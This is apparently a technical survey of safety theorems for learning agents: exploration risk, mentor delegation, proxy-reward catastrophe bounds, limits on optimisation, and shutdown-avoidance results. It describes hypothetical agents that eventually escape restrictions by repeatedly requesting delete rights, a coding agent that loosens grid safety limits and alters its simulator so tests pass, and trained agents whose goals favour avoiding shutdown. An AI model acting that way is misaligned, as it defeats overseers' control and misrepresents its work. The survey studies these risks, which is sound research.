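If E is accessible infinitely often, the agent infinitely often follows the policy that can cause E. Each try that doesn't overlap with another causes E with probability at least ε, so the chance of avoiding E for ever is zero. This works like a hazard with a floor, except that the floor applies to each try rather than each step. The agent never stops trying, even if it explores less and less often and its hazard per step falls towards zero.

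Some agents meet only a weaker standard, under which the gap to the best value shrinks to zero on average over time. One example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible world at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that world were real. For these agents, Cohen and colleagues prove that E happens or stops being accessible *regularly*, which means in a fixed share of all steps. An event could therefore remain possible forever, but at increasingly rare times.

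### Happening or becoming inaccessible

For a harmful event, advocates of restriction want the second outcome, in which the agent can no longer cause the event. When the event is the agent's own destruction, though, the paper calls such an agent "incapacitated". The word wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had the power to destroy itself. But an advanced agent in the real world would normally have that power, as people do, and could lose it only by losing a great deal else. The paper compares this to psychiatric hospitals, where even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves.

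Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined, since the theorem holds for any event with a formal description. They suggest, half seriously, defining it as the set of histories that a particular person at a terminal would judge to show a destroyed agent.

The theorem covers any event, including good ones, so it doesn't describe a drift towards harm. A research agent of this kind will either find a given cure or lose the ability to find it, and the office agent will either set up a backup or lose the ability to do so. The theorem is still alarming because disasters tend to make other events impossible, whereas finding a cure doesn't prevent a later disaster.

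The event could also be the agent's escape from a restriction. If the office agent can keep requesting delete rights, and each request has at least a fixed chance of approval, an asymptotically optimal agent will obtain them with probability 1. Such an agent will eventually exploit any loophole that stays open, so the case for making states completely unreachable is strongest here. But the theorem assumes an endless run and doesn't limit how long the escape takes, which could be a week or a trillion years.

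### A rational agent that gives up

Premise 3 fails for some agents that weigh the benefits of exploring against the drawbacks. A *Bayes-optimal* agent assigns a probability to each world it might be in, updates these probabilities as evidence arrives, and follows the policy with the highest average value across them. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified case in which such an agent stops exploring.

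The agent has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives no reward before some unknown step i and a reward of 1 at every step from i onward. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible i, starting from 0. It therefore assigns probability 1/4 to the second action giving a reward from the start. Each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10 per cent.

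Always taking the first action is worth 0.5. Trying the second action once at step 0, and keeping to it only if it pays, is worth

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore early on. Now suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every i up to 100 and raises the probability that the action never pays to 102/103. In that case another try wastes a step and leaves a value of at most 0.45. In the remaining cases the value can't exceed 1. Another try is therefore worth at most

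102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

compared with 0.5 for not trying. The first action reveals nothing about the second, so waiting doesn't change this calculation, and the agent never explores again.

The same arithmetic shows that a failed try at any step from 9 onwards is enough to end exploration. If the second action never gives a reward, the Bayes-optimal agent tries it at most ten times in an endless run. If each try also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance, unknown to the agent, of deleting a company's records, the total risk would be at most 0.1 per cent, whereas a strongly asymptotically optimal agent would delete them with probability 1. The Bayes-optimal agent's caution can also make it miss rewards. If the second action starts giving rewards at step 200 and the agent has already stopped trying it, the agent gets half the reward it could for the rest of time.

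This disproves the general claim that a learning agent must eventually reach every reachable state, but it doesn't make Bayesian agents safe. In a discussion of the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why the paper didn't just recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen replied that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its starting probabilities, and that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some choice of them. A bad choice can also make the agent explore too little. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how AIXI may never act optimally for this reason. It mentions adding Thompson sampling as a remedy, but that is one of the exploration methods the theorems show to be dangerous.

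Another reader objected that the paper's agent must prepare for worlds in which the laws of physics change tomorrow, whereas people know that they won't. Cohen answered that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. This is a good objection to the theorem as it stands, because the proof relies on a world with an arbitrary switch. A learner that could exclude such worlds might reasonably stop exploring after enough tries.

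### Frozen models and models that keep learning

Developers often freeze a model's weights before deploying it, but the theorem can still apply. The theorem's policy is also a fixed rule. It takes the whole history as input, so its behavior can change as evidence accumulates, much as a language model's responses depend on what is already in the conversation.

But there is no reason to think that any deployed model is asymptotically optimal in every computable world, and a model with limited memory can't be. In one of the paper's worlds, the agent gets a reward only when it correctly labels the current step number as prime or composite. After a long enough run of composite numbers, everything in the model's memory looks the same, so it can't tell when the next prime will come. A model that keeps notes in a file could solve this problem, but it would still have no reason to explore as the theorem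 requires. If a frozen model enters a bad state, the likely causes are chance, unusual inputs and flaws in what it learned.

A model that keeps learning from use comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, but a simple exploration rule can lead to the same conclusion without meeting them. Suppose the office agent takes a random action in 1 per cent of steps, and one of its ten actions deletes the records. Its chance of deleting them is then at least 0.1 per cent at every step, and its chance of not deleting them in 10,000 steps is at most about 1 in 22,000. Kim and Lee prove that their agent, AIQI, which explores in this way at a fixed rate for ever, comes within any chosen margin of the best value, under an assumption about what its predictions can represent.

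If the exploration rate falls as 1/t, where t is the step number, deletion is still certain eventually, because its probability at each step is at least 1/(10t) and these probabilities have an infinite sum. Cohen and colleagues point out that this rate isn't enough to learn every computable world, since some patterns might appear only once in 2^t steps. Deletion can take a very long time, however. If random choice is its only cause, the records survive 10,000 steps with probability 37 per cent and a million steps with probability 24 per cent. At a rate of 1/t², they may survive for ever. Whether a real learner is doomed therefore depends on its exploration schedule and its horizon, neither of which the theorem settles.

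A limit on the number of steps can even give an exploring agent a reason to be cautious. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) studies an agent that must learn how its environment works under such a limit. Entering an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave, ends its exploration, so an agent whose only objective is to learn does better by avoiding such states at certain times.

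### Why theory assumes that mistakes are reversible

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids these problems by assuming *ergodicity*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Nothing is then irreversible, so the agent can make up for any mistake. Researchers assume this because they can't prove the guarantees they want without it or something similar.

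*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains why with an agent that has two actions, *a* and *b*. In one world, *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, and *b* leads to a state with no reward and no way out. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. The agent can learn which world it is in only by acting, and it can't undo a wrong first action, so no algorithm can do well in both worlds. The example contains no strange switches or changing laws of physics, which supports Cohen's reply about realistic uncertainty.

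Theorists usually measure success by *regret*, which is how far an agent's total reward falls short of the best policy's, and they look for algorithms whose average regret per step goes to zero. Kosoy describes two common ways to make this possible, which are to assume that there are no traps or to divide time into episodes and return the agent to the start after each. Some versions of the second leave out the reset and judge each episode from wherever the agent is when it begins, so an agent can fall into a trap and still get a good score. Kosoy observes that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

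Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of asymptotic optimality in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They call the two-action problem "Heaven or Hell" and note that an agent in Hell counts as a success under that criterion. If we instead measure regret against an agent that went to Heaven, the agent in Hell loses almost one full point at every step.

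Theorists routinely make simplifying assumptions, and many do little harm. For example, an algorithm built for one kind of random noise usually works only slightly worse with another. Cohen and colleagues argue that ergodicity is different, because an algorithm that assumes it ignores the failures that matter most. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

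### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen concludes in the forum post that an agent should leave exploration to someone trustworthy: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." The paper presents an agent called *Mentee* that works this way. It starts with probabilities for possible worlds and for the policies its mentor might follow. At each step it estimates how much it would learn by handing control to the mentor for a while, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs.

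Cohen and colleagues prove that if Mentee gives little weight to the distant future, the probability that it hands control to the mentor goes to zero, and its value ends up at least as high as the mentor's. The probability goes to zero because Mentee begins with a finite amount of uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn.

The test of Mentee used a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, including Inq, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The test was small and the mentor knew every danger in advance,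 so the result shows what delegation can achieve in the best case.

Mentee's exploration is safe if its mentor is, but nothing guarantees that the rest of its behaviour is. Even when it isn't exploring, it may take an unfamiliar action that it wrongly believes is the best one available, and destroy itself. A follow-up paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), addresses this gap. It describes an agent that collects its most probable models of the world until they cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief, and then picks the policy with the best worst case among them. A new action looks bad to this agent if even one of these models predicts disaster.

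By raising the setting far enough above 95 per cent, the designers can make the probability that the agent is *ever* the first to cause a given kind of event as small as they like. The event will very probably never happen unless the mentor causes it first. The agent still matches its mentor's performance in the long run, and its requests for help still fade out. The designers don't need to describe the event, as long as it belongs to a class they allowed for when they chose the agent's models.

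This result counts against both premise 3 and the conclusion that only unreachability can guarantee safety. Even if the agent runs forever and the bad event stays reachable throughout, there is a proven bound on the chance that the agent causes it. The bound assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and the calculations require far too much computation to carry out in general.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a related form of caution in a two-action problem that may contain a trap. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs a single probability that the world is risky, and that number may be wrong. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't commit to a single probability, and chooses between actions by comparing their worst cases.

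Kosoy obtains a guarantee for simpler worlds, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must have some minimum chance of taking an optimal action in each state. The agent acts on one hypothesis at a time. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis, and if not, it lets the advisor choose. It also drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, which carries a small risk. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its regret grows a thousandfold, while the number of times it delegates grows only about tenfold.

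*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps in which it asks its mentor for help shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In the paper, the reward at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the rewards is the chance of surviving the whole run. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, and advice about one region reveals nothing about the others. For example, with a million steps, 10,000 regions and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least nine tenths of the regions. In one version of the construction, each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so an agent that makes about 450,000 wrong guesses has roughly a 1 in 77,000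 chance of survival.

The prospects are much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting where no mistake is catastrophic. The agent then follows what it has learned, but asks for help whenever a situation is too unlike those in which the mentor has shown it what to do. As the run gets longer, the total risk the agent adds beyond the mentor's own goes to zero, and so does the share of steps in which it asks for help.

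Plaut and colleagues later extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high rewards in worlds with irreversible states and infinitely many situations. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and more than 530,000 when n is 10. At that second bound, the mentor would choose over half of the actions. The agent must also be able to measure exactly how far a new situation is from familiar ones, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

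## Optimisation: whether a flawed objective leads into unsafe states

Chance and exploration can take a system into a bad state by accident, whereas optimisation can steer it towards or away from one. Suppose a company pays for storage by the gigabyte and rewards its office agent for keeping the database small. Deleting the records gives the best possible score, so a capable agent with delete rights will delete them, while a less capable one may never find the command. If the company instead deducts 5,000 points for losing the records, a capable agent has a reason to set up a backup, and its hazard may fall below that of an agent acting at random. The state in which the records are lost is equally reachable at the start under both scoring rules.

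A system therefore seeks a bad state only if the objective, as the system pursues it, gives a high score to that state or to a route through it. The second case is easier to overlook. An agent that earns points only for finished tasks gets none for deleting the records, but if they take up most of a full disk, deleting them may be the quickest way to keep working. Leaving the records out of the objective does no harm if the agent does not have permission to delete them, which is why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that incompleteness alone does not make an objective unsafe. The danger also depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

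Sometimes an objective rewards a means as if it were an end. For example, a manager might give points for free disk space because free space usually helps with the work. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which rewarding such a means even slightly leads an optimising agent to do badly by the standard people care about.

Most known cases of this kind are harmless. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that optimising an approximate reward too hard often steers agents into degenerate states that satisfy the metric but violate its intent. In a well-known example, an agent was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, so it put a bucket over its head. Failures like this don't call for a safety guarantee. Premise 3 depends on whether a more capable agent with a flawed objective would end up in a disastrous state,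 and on how flawed the objective would have to be.

### A capable agent with an approximate reward

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most developed argument that a flawed objective would lead an AI system into unsafe states. Its model uses *outcomes* rather than states. An outcome is everything the agent observes over a whole run, such as all the prompts, data and test logs that a coding agent receives. The environment determines how probable each outcome is under each policy. The *true reward*, a number between −1 and 1, measures how much the designer values an outcome. The agent instead receives a *proxy reward*, an approximation that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

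Both rewards are "consequentialist", which here means that they depend only on the outcome. The theorems do not cover objectives based on the actions themselves, such as imitating what people do.

To say what counts as a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance:

- An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or the true reward. A neural network with random weights is an example. The best expected true reward that such a policy can achieve is V₀, the "contemporary value".
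- An *uninformed reward* also contains no information about either, but the agent that pursues it is fully capable. The best expected true reward that results is V̄, the "primordial value".

A robot with an uninformed policy falls over and lies there, so V₀ is roughly the value of leaving things as they are. A superintelligent robot with an uninformed reward rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal, and little of what people value survives. Marklund and colleagues therefore expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ well above it. They place a threshold V† between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic. In their example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so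 the tests still pass. A random agent would be unlikely to get a single change accepted.

This argument is almost the opposite of the argument from chance, since here skilled systems are dangerous and incompetent ones are safe. It fits the power grid, where causing harm takes many correct steps, better than it fits an office agent, which can cause harm with one wrong command.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) have since changed the definition in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They call a measure based on pursuing an unrelated goal "problematic" because it depends on non-obvious facts about what such an agent would achieve. They now use a *baseline value*, the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and an *orthogonal value*, the value of a very simply described course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Performance is catastrophic to degree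 η if it lies at least that fraction of the way down from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. In a small grid world where the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, a result of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree one half. The theorems below use the older definition.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy can produce it. Unlike reachability, which is yes or no, attainability is a matter of degree. If a perfectly informed agent could bring about an outcome in three attempts out of ten, its attainability is 0.3. Since the designer doesn't know which environment is the real one, the theorem averages attainability over the possible environments, and p(o) denotes this average for an outcome o.

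Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent's expected true reward is to reach the threshold:

information in bits ≥ d(V† ‖ b) ÷ (the highest p(o) of any outcome).

Here b is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that an agent gets when it pursues an uninformed reward. The numerator is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL term, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

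d(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that the set of outcomes the agent can bring about gives no information about which of them are good.

For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline b of 0.01, the KL term is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If the highest attainability is one in a million, dividing the KL term by it gives about 2.33 million bits.

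A special case in the paper shows where the KL term and the division by attainability come from. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and 1 per cent are safe. Each outcome also carries one of a million labels, assigned at random, and the environment allows only the outcomes with one particular label. The designer doesn't know which label that will be, so the proxy has to rank outcomes well under all of them. Under any one label, raising the chance that the top-ranked outcome is safe from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits. Nothing learned under one label helps with another, so all million labels together take at least 2.33 million bits. The KL term is thus the information needed to find one acceptable outcome, and dividing by attainability accounts for the alternatives the designer must prepare in case the first choices turn out to be impossible.

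But 2.33 million bits is only 291 kilobytes, less than many photographs. If every bit had to come from a person choosing between two outcomes, the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices, which would be expensive but perhaps feasible for a large company. With these numbers, the theorem doesn't show that a safe proxy is impractical. It gives only a minimum, so 291 kilobytes may not be enough, and a proxy can contain a lot of information about preferences that are irrelevant to safety.

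### When the requirement becomes prohibitive

The two factors behave very differently as safe outcomes become rarer and harder to attain. With the threshold still at 0.5, the minimum size of the proxy's information is:

| Baseline b | Attainability one in a million | One in a billion | One in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 megabytes | 0.3 gigabytes | 0.3 terabytes |
| One in a million | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
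| 10^−30 | 6.1 megabytes | 6.1 gigabytes | 6.1 terabytes |

The requirement depends on rarity only through its logarithm. Lowering the baseline by a factor of 10^28, from 0.01 to 10^−30, multiplies the requirement by just 21, while making outcomes a thousand times less attainable multiplies it by a thousand.

Marklund and colleagues reach much larger totals for their coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte estimate is doubtful. Writing out a complete outcome may take a terabyte, but the KL term depends on the number of bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which by their own derivation is the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose a run is safe if it meets 1,000 yes-or-no requirements, and a random outcome has an independent one-in-two chance of meeting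 each. Only one in 2^1000 outcomes is then safe, but the KL term is just about 500 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, that gives 62 megabytes. For a single safe outcome to take a terabyte, only about one in 2^(8 trillion) outcomes could be safe, so nearly every bit of the agent's logs would have to be right.

Attainability can make the requirement prohibitive far more easily. Suppose 1,000 customers each pick one of two products at random, and the agent can't influence them. No policy can then produce any exact record of the run with a probability above 2^−1000, so Theorem 1 requires a number of bits that is more than 300 digits long. This absurd result follows from the assumption that rewards are independent, which implies that judging one run tells the designer nothing about another that differs only in one customer's choice.

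Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into groups called cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same true reward, but the rewards of different cells are still independent. The bound has the same form, but the denominator is now the best chance of landing anywhere in a cell. If the customers' choices don't matter, all 2^1000 records can belong to one cell, and the agent may be able to reach that cell almost every time. The minimum then drops to two or three bits.

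They argue that grouping is nevertheless unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. In the extreme version they analyse, the environment is deterministic and either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, so the cell is exactly as hard to attain as any one of its members. The bound depends heavily on this assumption. For example, a cell might contain a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are attainable together or not at all, the bound stays at 2.33 million bits. If their chances are independent, at least one is attainable with probability 63 per cent, and the bound falls below 4 bits.

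Real cases lie somewhere in between. If nobody can cure a disease within a year, all the outcomes in which the agent cures it by then are impossible for the same reason, and the designer needs a fallback. "The records are intact on Friday", however, can come true in countless ways, and hardly anything rules them all out. The bound also uses the most attainable cell, whether good or bad. If an agent can always switch itself off, one cell has an attainability near one, and the theorem then places almost no requirement on the proxy. The agent may still be unsafe, because the proxy may score some disastrous outcome higher than switching off.

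### Removing unsafe outcomes

Advocates of restriction would change what the agent can attain instead of improving the proxy. This appears to escape Theorem 1, which assumes that the set of attainable outcomes carries no information about which ones are good. If engineers have removed the unsafe outcomes and kept the safe ones, attainability is excellent evidence of safety. In the special case with the labels, an agent left with only safe outcomes would do no harm even if its proxy were pure noise.

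But the engineers need to know which outcomes to remove, and that is also information about the true reward. Suppose they write a list of permitted outcomes in advance, knowing as little about the environment as the proxy's designer does. An agent that maximises its proxy within the list behaves exactly like an unrestricted agent whose proxy ranks every forbidden outcome below every permitted one, as long as at least one permitted outcome is attainable. Theorem 1 applies to that second agent, so the list and the proxy together must contain at least as many bits as a safe proxy would need alone. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can usually patch a reward against any identified failure, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A list of forbidden outcomes would be incomplete for the same reason.

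Restriction becomes cheaper than this when engineers know something about how the environment works. Revoking the office agent's delete rights and closing the route to regaining them excludes every run in which the agent deletes the records, however the rest of the run goes, and nobody has to judge those runs one by one. Engineers can also restrict actions, which a consequentialist reward can't grade. An agent that stops and calls a person whenever it has no permitted action left has a fallback that doesn't depend on a ranking of outcomes. (Whether a large enough penalty could do the same work is a separate matter.)

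### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues instead propose keeping the flawed proxy but limiting how hard the agent optimises it. Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, starts from the best uninformed policies, each with equal probability. Optimisation then multiplies each policy's weight by exp(λf), where f is the policy's expected proxy reward, in the same way that training from human feedback reweights answers. Here λ is the optimisation pressure and takes the place of 1/β.

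At λ = 0, the agent picks among the uninformed policies at random and achieves V₀. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any budget of bits above zero, some proxy within the budget and some positive λ give an expected true reward above V₀, as long as the uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. Their proxy in the proof is a faint copy of the true reward with random noise added. As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward at first grows in proportion to the variance in true reward among the uninformed policies. This variance is positive if the policies differ, so a little optimisation helps.

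An invented example shows why more optimisation pressure can then do harm. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, all equally likely at the start. Of these, 900 are ordinary, with a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.5. Another 99 are helpful, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.8. The last is disastrous, with a true reward of −1, but a flaw in the proxy gives it the highest proxy reward, 2.

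| Pressure λ | Expected true reward | Chance of the disastrous policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5 | −0.26 | 59% |
| 10 | −0.99 | 99.6% |

Expected reward peaks at an optimisation pressure of about 2, where the disastrous policy is 32 times as likely as it is without optimisation. Goldilocks' Law concerns averages, and the setting that is best on average can still be unacceptable if the rare disaster is irreversible. No value of λ reduces the chance of disaster to zero. Following the law lowers the risk compared with full optimisation, but leaves every state reachable.

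A company also can't use the theorem to work out where the peak is, how much it gains there, or whether its own proxy is one of those that help. Marklund and colleagues mention two common ways to limit the pressure, keeping the trained model close to the original and stopping training early, but both also limit how useful the system can be. They consider it more promising to let the agent keep learning what people want while it works, since their theorems cover only an objective fixed at the start. They leave open what happens with frozen models, which don't explicitly optimise anything once deployed, though some researchers worry that such models may behave as if they did.

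### Proxies that lead to the worst state

Theorem 1 concerns all proxies that contain too little information. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask instead whether a proxy can pass a strict test and still be disastrous. In their model, training guarantees that the agent's values resemble human values to a specified degree. The agent then optimises with increasing power until nearly all the probability lies on the states it values most. A proxy is *catastrophic* if this optimisation drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and optimisation method.

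Their railway example has two trains and two switches, which give four possible states:

| Trains that turn | Human value | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both, causing a crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values are correct for three of the four states, but a powerful enough optimiser will still cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if the world has finitely many states and people regard none of them as perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic while being wrong about only one state. If some states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of those and at least one more. With 1,000 states, of which 200 are perfect, it must be wrong about at least 201. In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough, because a catastrophic proxy can match human values everywhere except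 for a very narrow spike at the worst state.

Cross and colleagues state that these proofs show catastrophic proxies exist, but not that they are likely. They describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned. To estimate the chance of a bad one, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. One could assume that training favours simple functions, but what counts as simple depends on the programming language, so choosing the language can make the probability of any given proxy as high or as low as one likes.

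The railway example also supports restriction. If a mechanical lock prevents the trains from both turning, the agent can no longer cause the crash, and the best remaining state for the agent is also the best one for people. The proxy is still flawed, but the flaw no longer matters. Even an agent with the worst possible values could do no more harm than send the first train on an unnecessary detour.

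A further theorem generalises this to cases where human value depends on several attributes and the agent cares about all of them but may weigh them differently. A restaurant agent, for instance, might value both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, yet choose to serve a huge number of terrible meals. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy of this kind drives human value to a given level or below if and only if some point on the frontier, where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, has a value at or below that level. A restriction therefore has to rule out enough states that every point on the new frontier is acceptable. If it does, no wrong weighting of the attributes can lead a powerful optimiser to an unacceptable result. For the restaurant, a minimum level of satisfaction would be enough, provided that the number of meals can't fall too low either.

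Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best. In the example with 1,000 policies, picking from the top tenth gives an expected true reward of 0.78 and a 1 per cent chance of the disastrous policy. Both figures are better than those in the best row of the earlier table, but the chance of disaster is still ten times what it was without optimisation.

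### Goals that favour staying switched on

A theorem about shutdown in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) comes closer to estimating how likely a bad goal is. The theorem assumes that training gives an agent a goal picked at random from all those that would have made it behave as it did in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" led to the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin after training, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

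The agent then enters a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. It can collect the reward for shutting down only once. If it carries on, it can reach *recurrent* states, which some policy can revisit indefinitely, collecting the reward each time. Suppose a goal assigns 20 points to shutdown and 1 point to a recurrent state, and that all future visits to that state are together worth 10 visits today. Shutting down is worth 20 points and carrying on is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 point and carrying on is worth 200, so the agent carries on. The new goal fits the training data just as well, because neither state appeared in training.

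Each suitable recurrent state allows a different swap. With n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown. This minimum is half for one such state and 99 per cent for 99. Because n depends on which states the agent can reach, a restriction that leaves fewer recurrent states lowers the minimum.

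Avoiding shutdown isn't necessarily an unsafe state in itself. It matters mainly because an agent that nobody can switch off can still reach other states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that avoiding shutdown is still far from disempowering humanity. Thorstad's objections target an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, but two also apply to Krakovna and Kramar's work, which builds on that theorem.

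One objection uses a thought experiment in which engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting implies that most goals favour going there, which, if right, gives engineers an easy solution. But if a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument is no longer convincing.

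Thorstad's other objection is that the number of bad goals an agent could have had is little evidence of how likely it is to get one. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, but listing more crimes doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible outcome, but it doesn't show how an agent would act after long training to maximise a narrow score.

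These objections concern an assumption that the power-seeking theorem shares with Theorem 1. If rewards are independent across outcomes, or if the rewards of unseen states can be swapped freely, then training on familiar cases teaches the agent nothing about unfamiliar ones. Language models carry some of what they learn over to new situations, so both results probably overstate the danger for them. But an optimiser goes to the state it scores highest, so an agent that judges most new states correctly may still be unsafe. If it overrates even one disastrous state by enough, as in the railway example, it will go there.

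## Whether a penalty can do the work of a constraint

In the railway example, a simpler option than mechanically locking the switches is to include a huge penalty for crashes in the objective, if the designers know that a crash is the worst outcome. This works in a known, finite world, so it is a counterexample to the strong reading of premise 1, which holds that no objective can produce a policy that avoids bad acts entirely.

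### A penalty that outweighs everything else

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, study a switch that gives control of a vehicle either to an experimental controller or to a trusted backup. Their theorem covers any system with finitely many states in which each action has one definite result. Let n be the number of states and r_max the highest reward for a single step. A reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as one now, where γ is below 1. No ordinary reward may be negative. In every unsafe state, the designer replaces the reward with

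−r_max / (γ^n (1 − γ)).

If a safe policy exists, the policy with the highest total reward is then safe, and it earns as much as any safe policy can. If the highest total reward is negative, no safe policy exists.

The proof starts from the fact that ordinary rewards can never total more than r_max/(1 − γ). A policy that looks only at the current state must start repeating itself within n steps, so if it ever enters the unsafe set, it does so within those steps. Discounting shrinks the penalty over that time by at most a factor of γ^n, which the formula cancels. The penalty for a single visit therefore exceeds all the rewards a policy can earn and makes its total negative, while a safe policy's total is at least zero.

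With 100 states, a top reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is at most 100 and the penalty is 273. With 10,000 states, the penalty is about 4 × 10^45, which is too large for a standard 32-bit number. Miller and colleagues use the maximum length of a run in place of n in their experiments. For runs of 400 steps and their γ of 0.995, the formula gives a manageable penalty of about 1,500.

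If actions have random results, the designer must also divide by the probability of the least likely path of n steps. The office agent has three states (rights held, rights given up, records lost), and its least likely transition has probability 0.0001. The paper's worst-case estimate of the path's probability is 0.0001³, or one in a trillion. With γ = 0.99, the penalty comes to more than 100 trillion points.

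Comparing the two options directly shows that a far smaller penalty is enough. Suppose delete rights add 0.1 points per task but carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing the records. Over one task, giving up the rights is better if the penalty exceeds 0.1 ÷ 0.0001, or 1,000 points. A patient agent may need no penalty at all. Suppose losing the records ends its work, each task earns 1 point without the rights, and the discount factor γ is 0.9999. Working without the rights is then worth 10,000 points in total, while working with them is worth only about 5,500.

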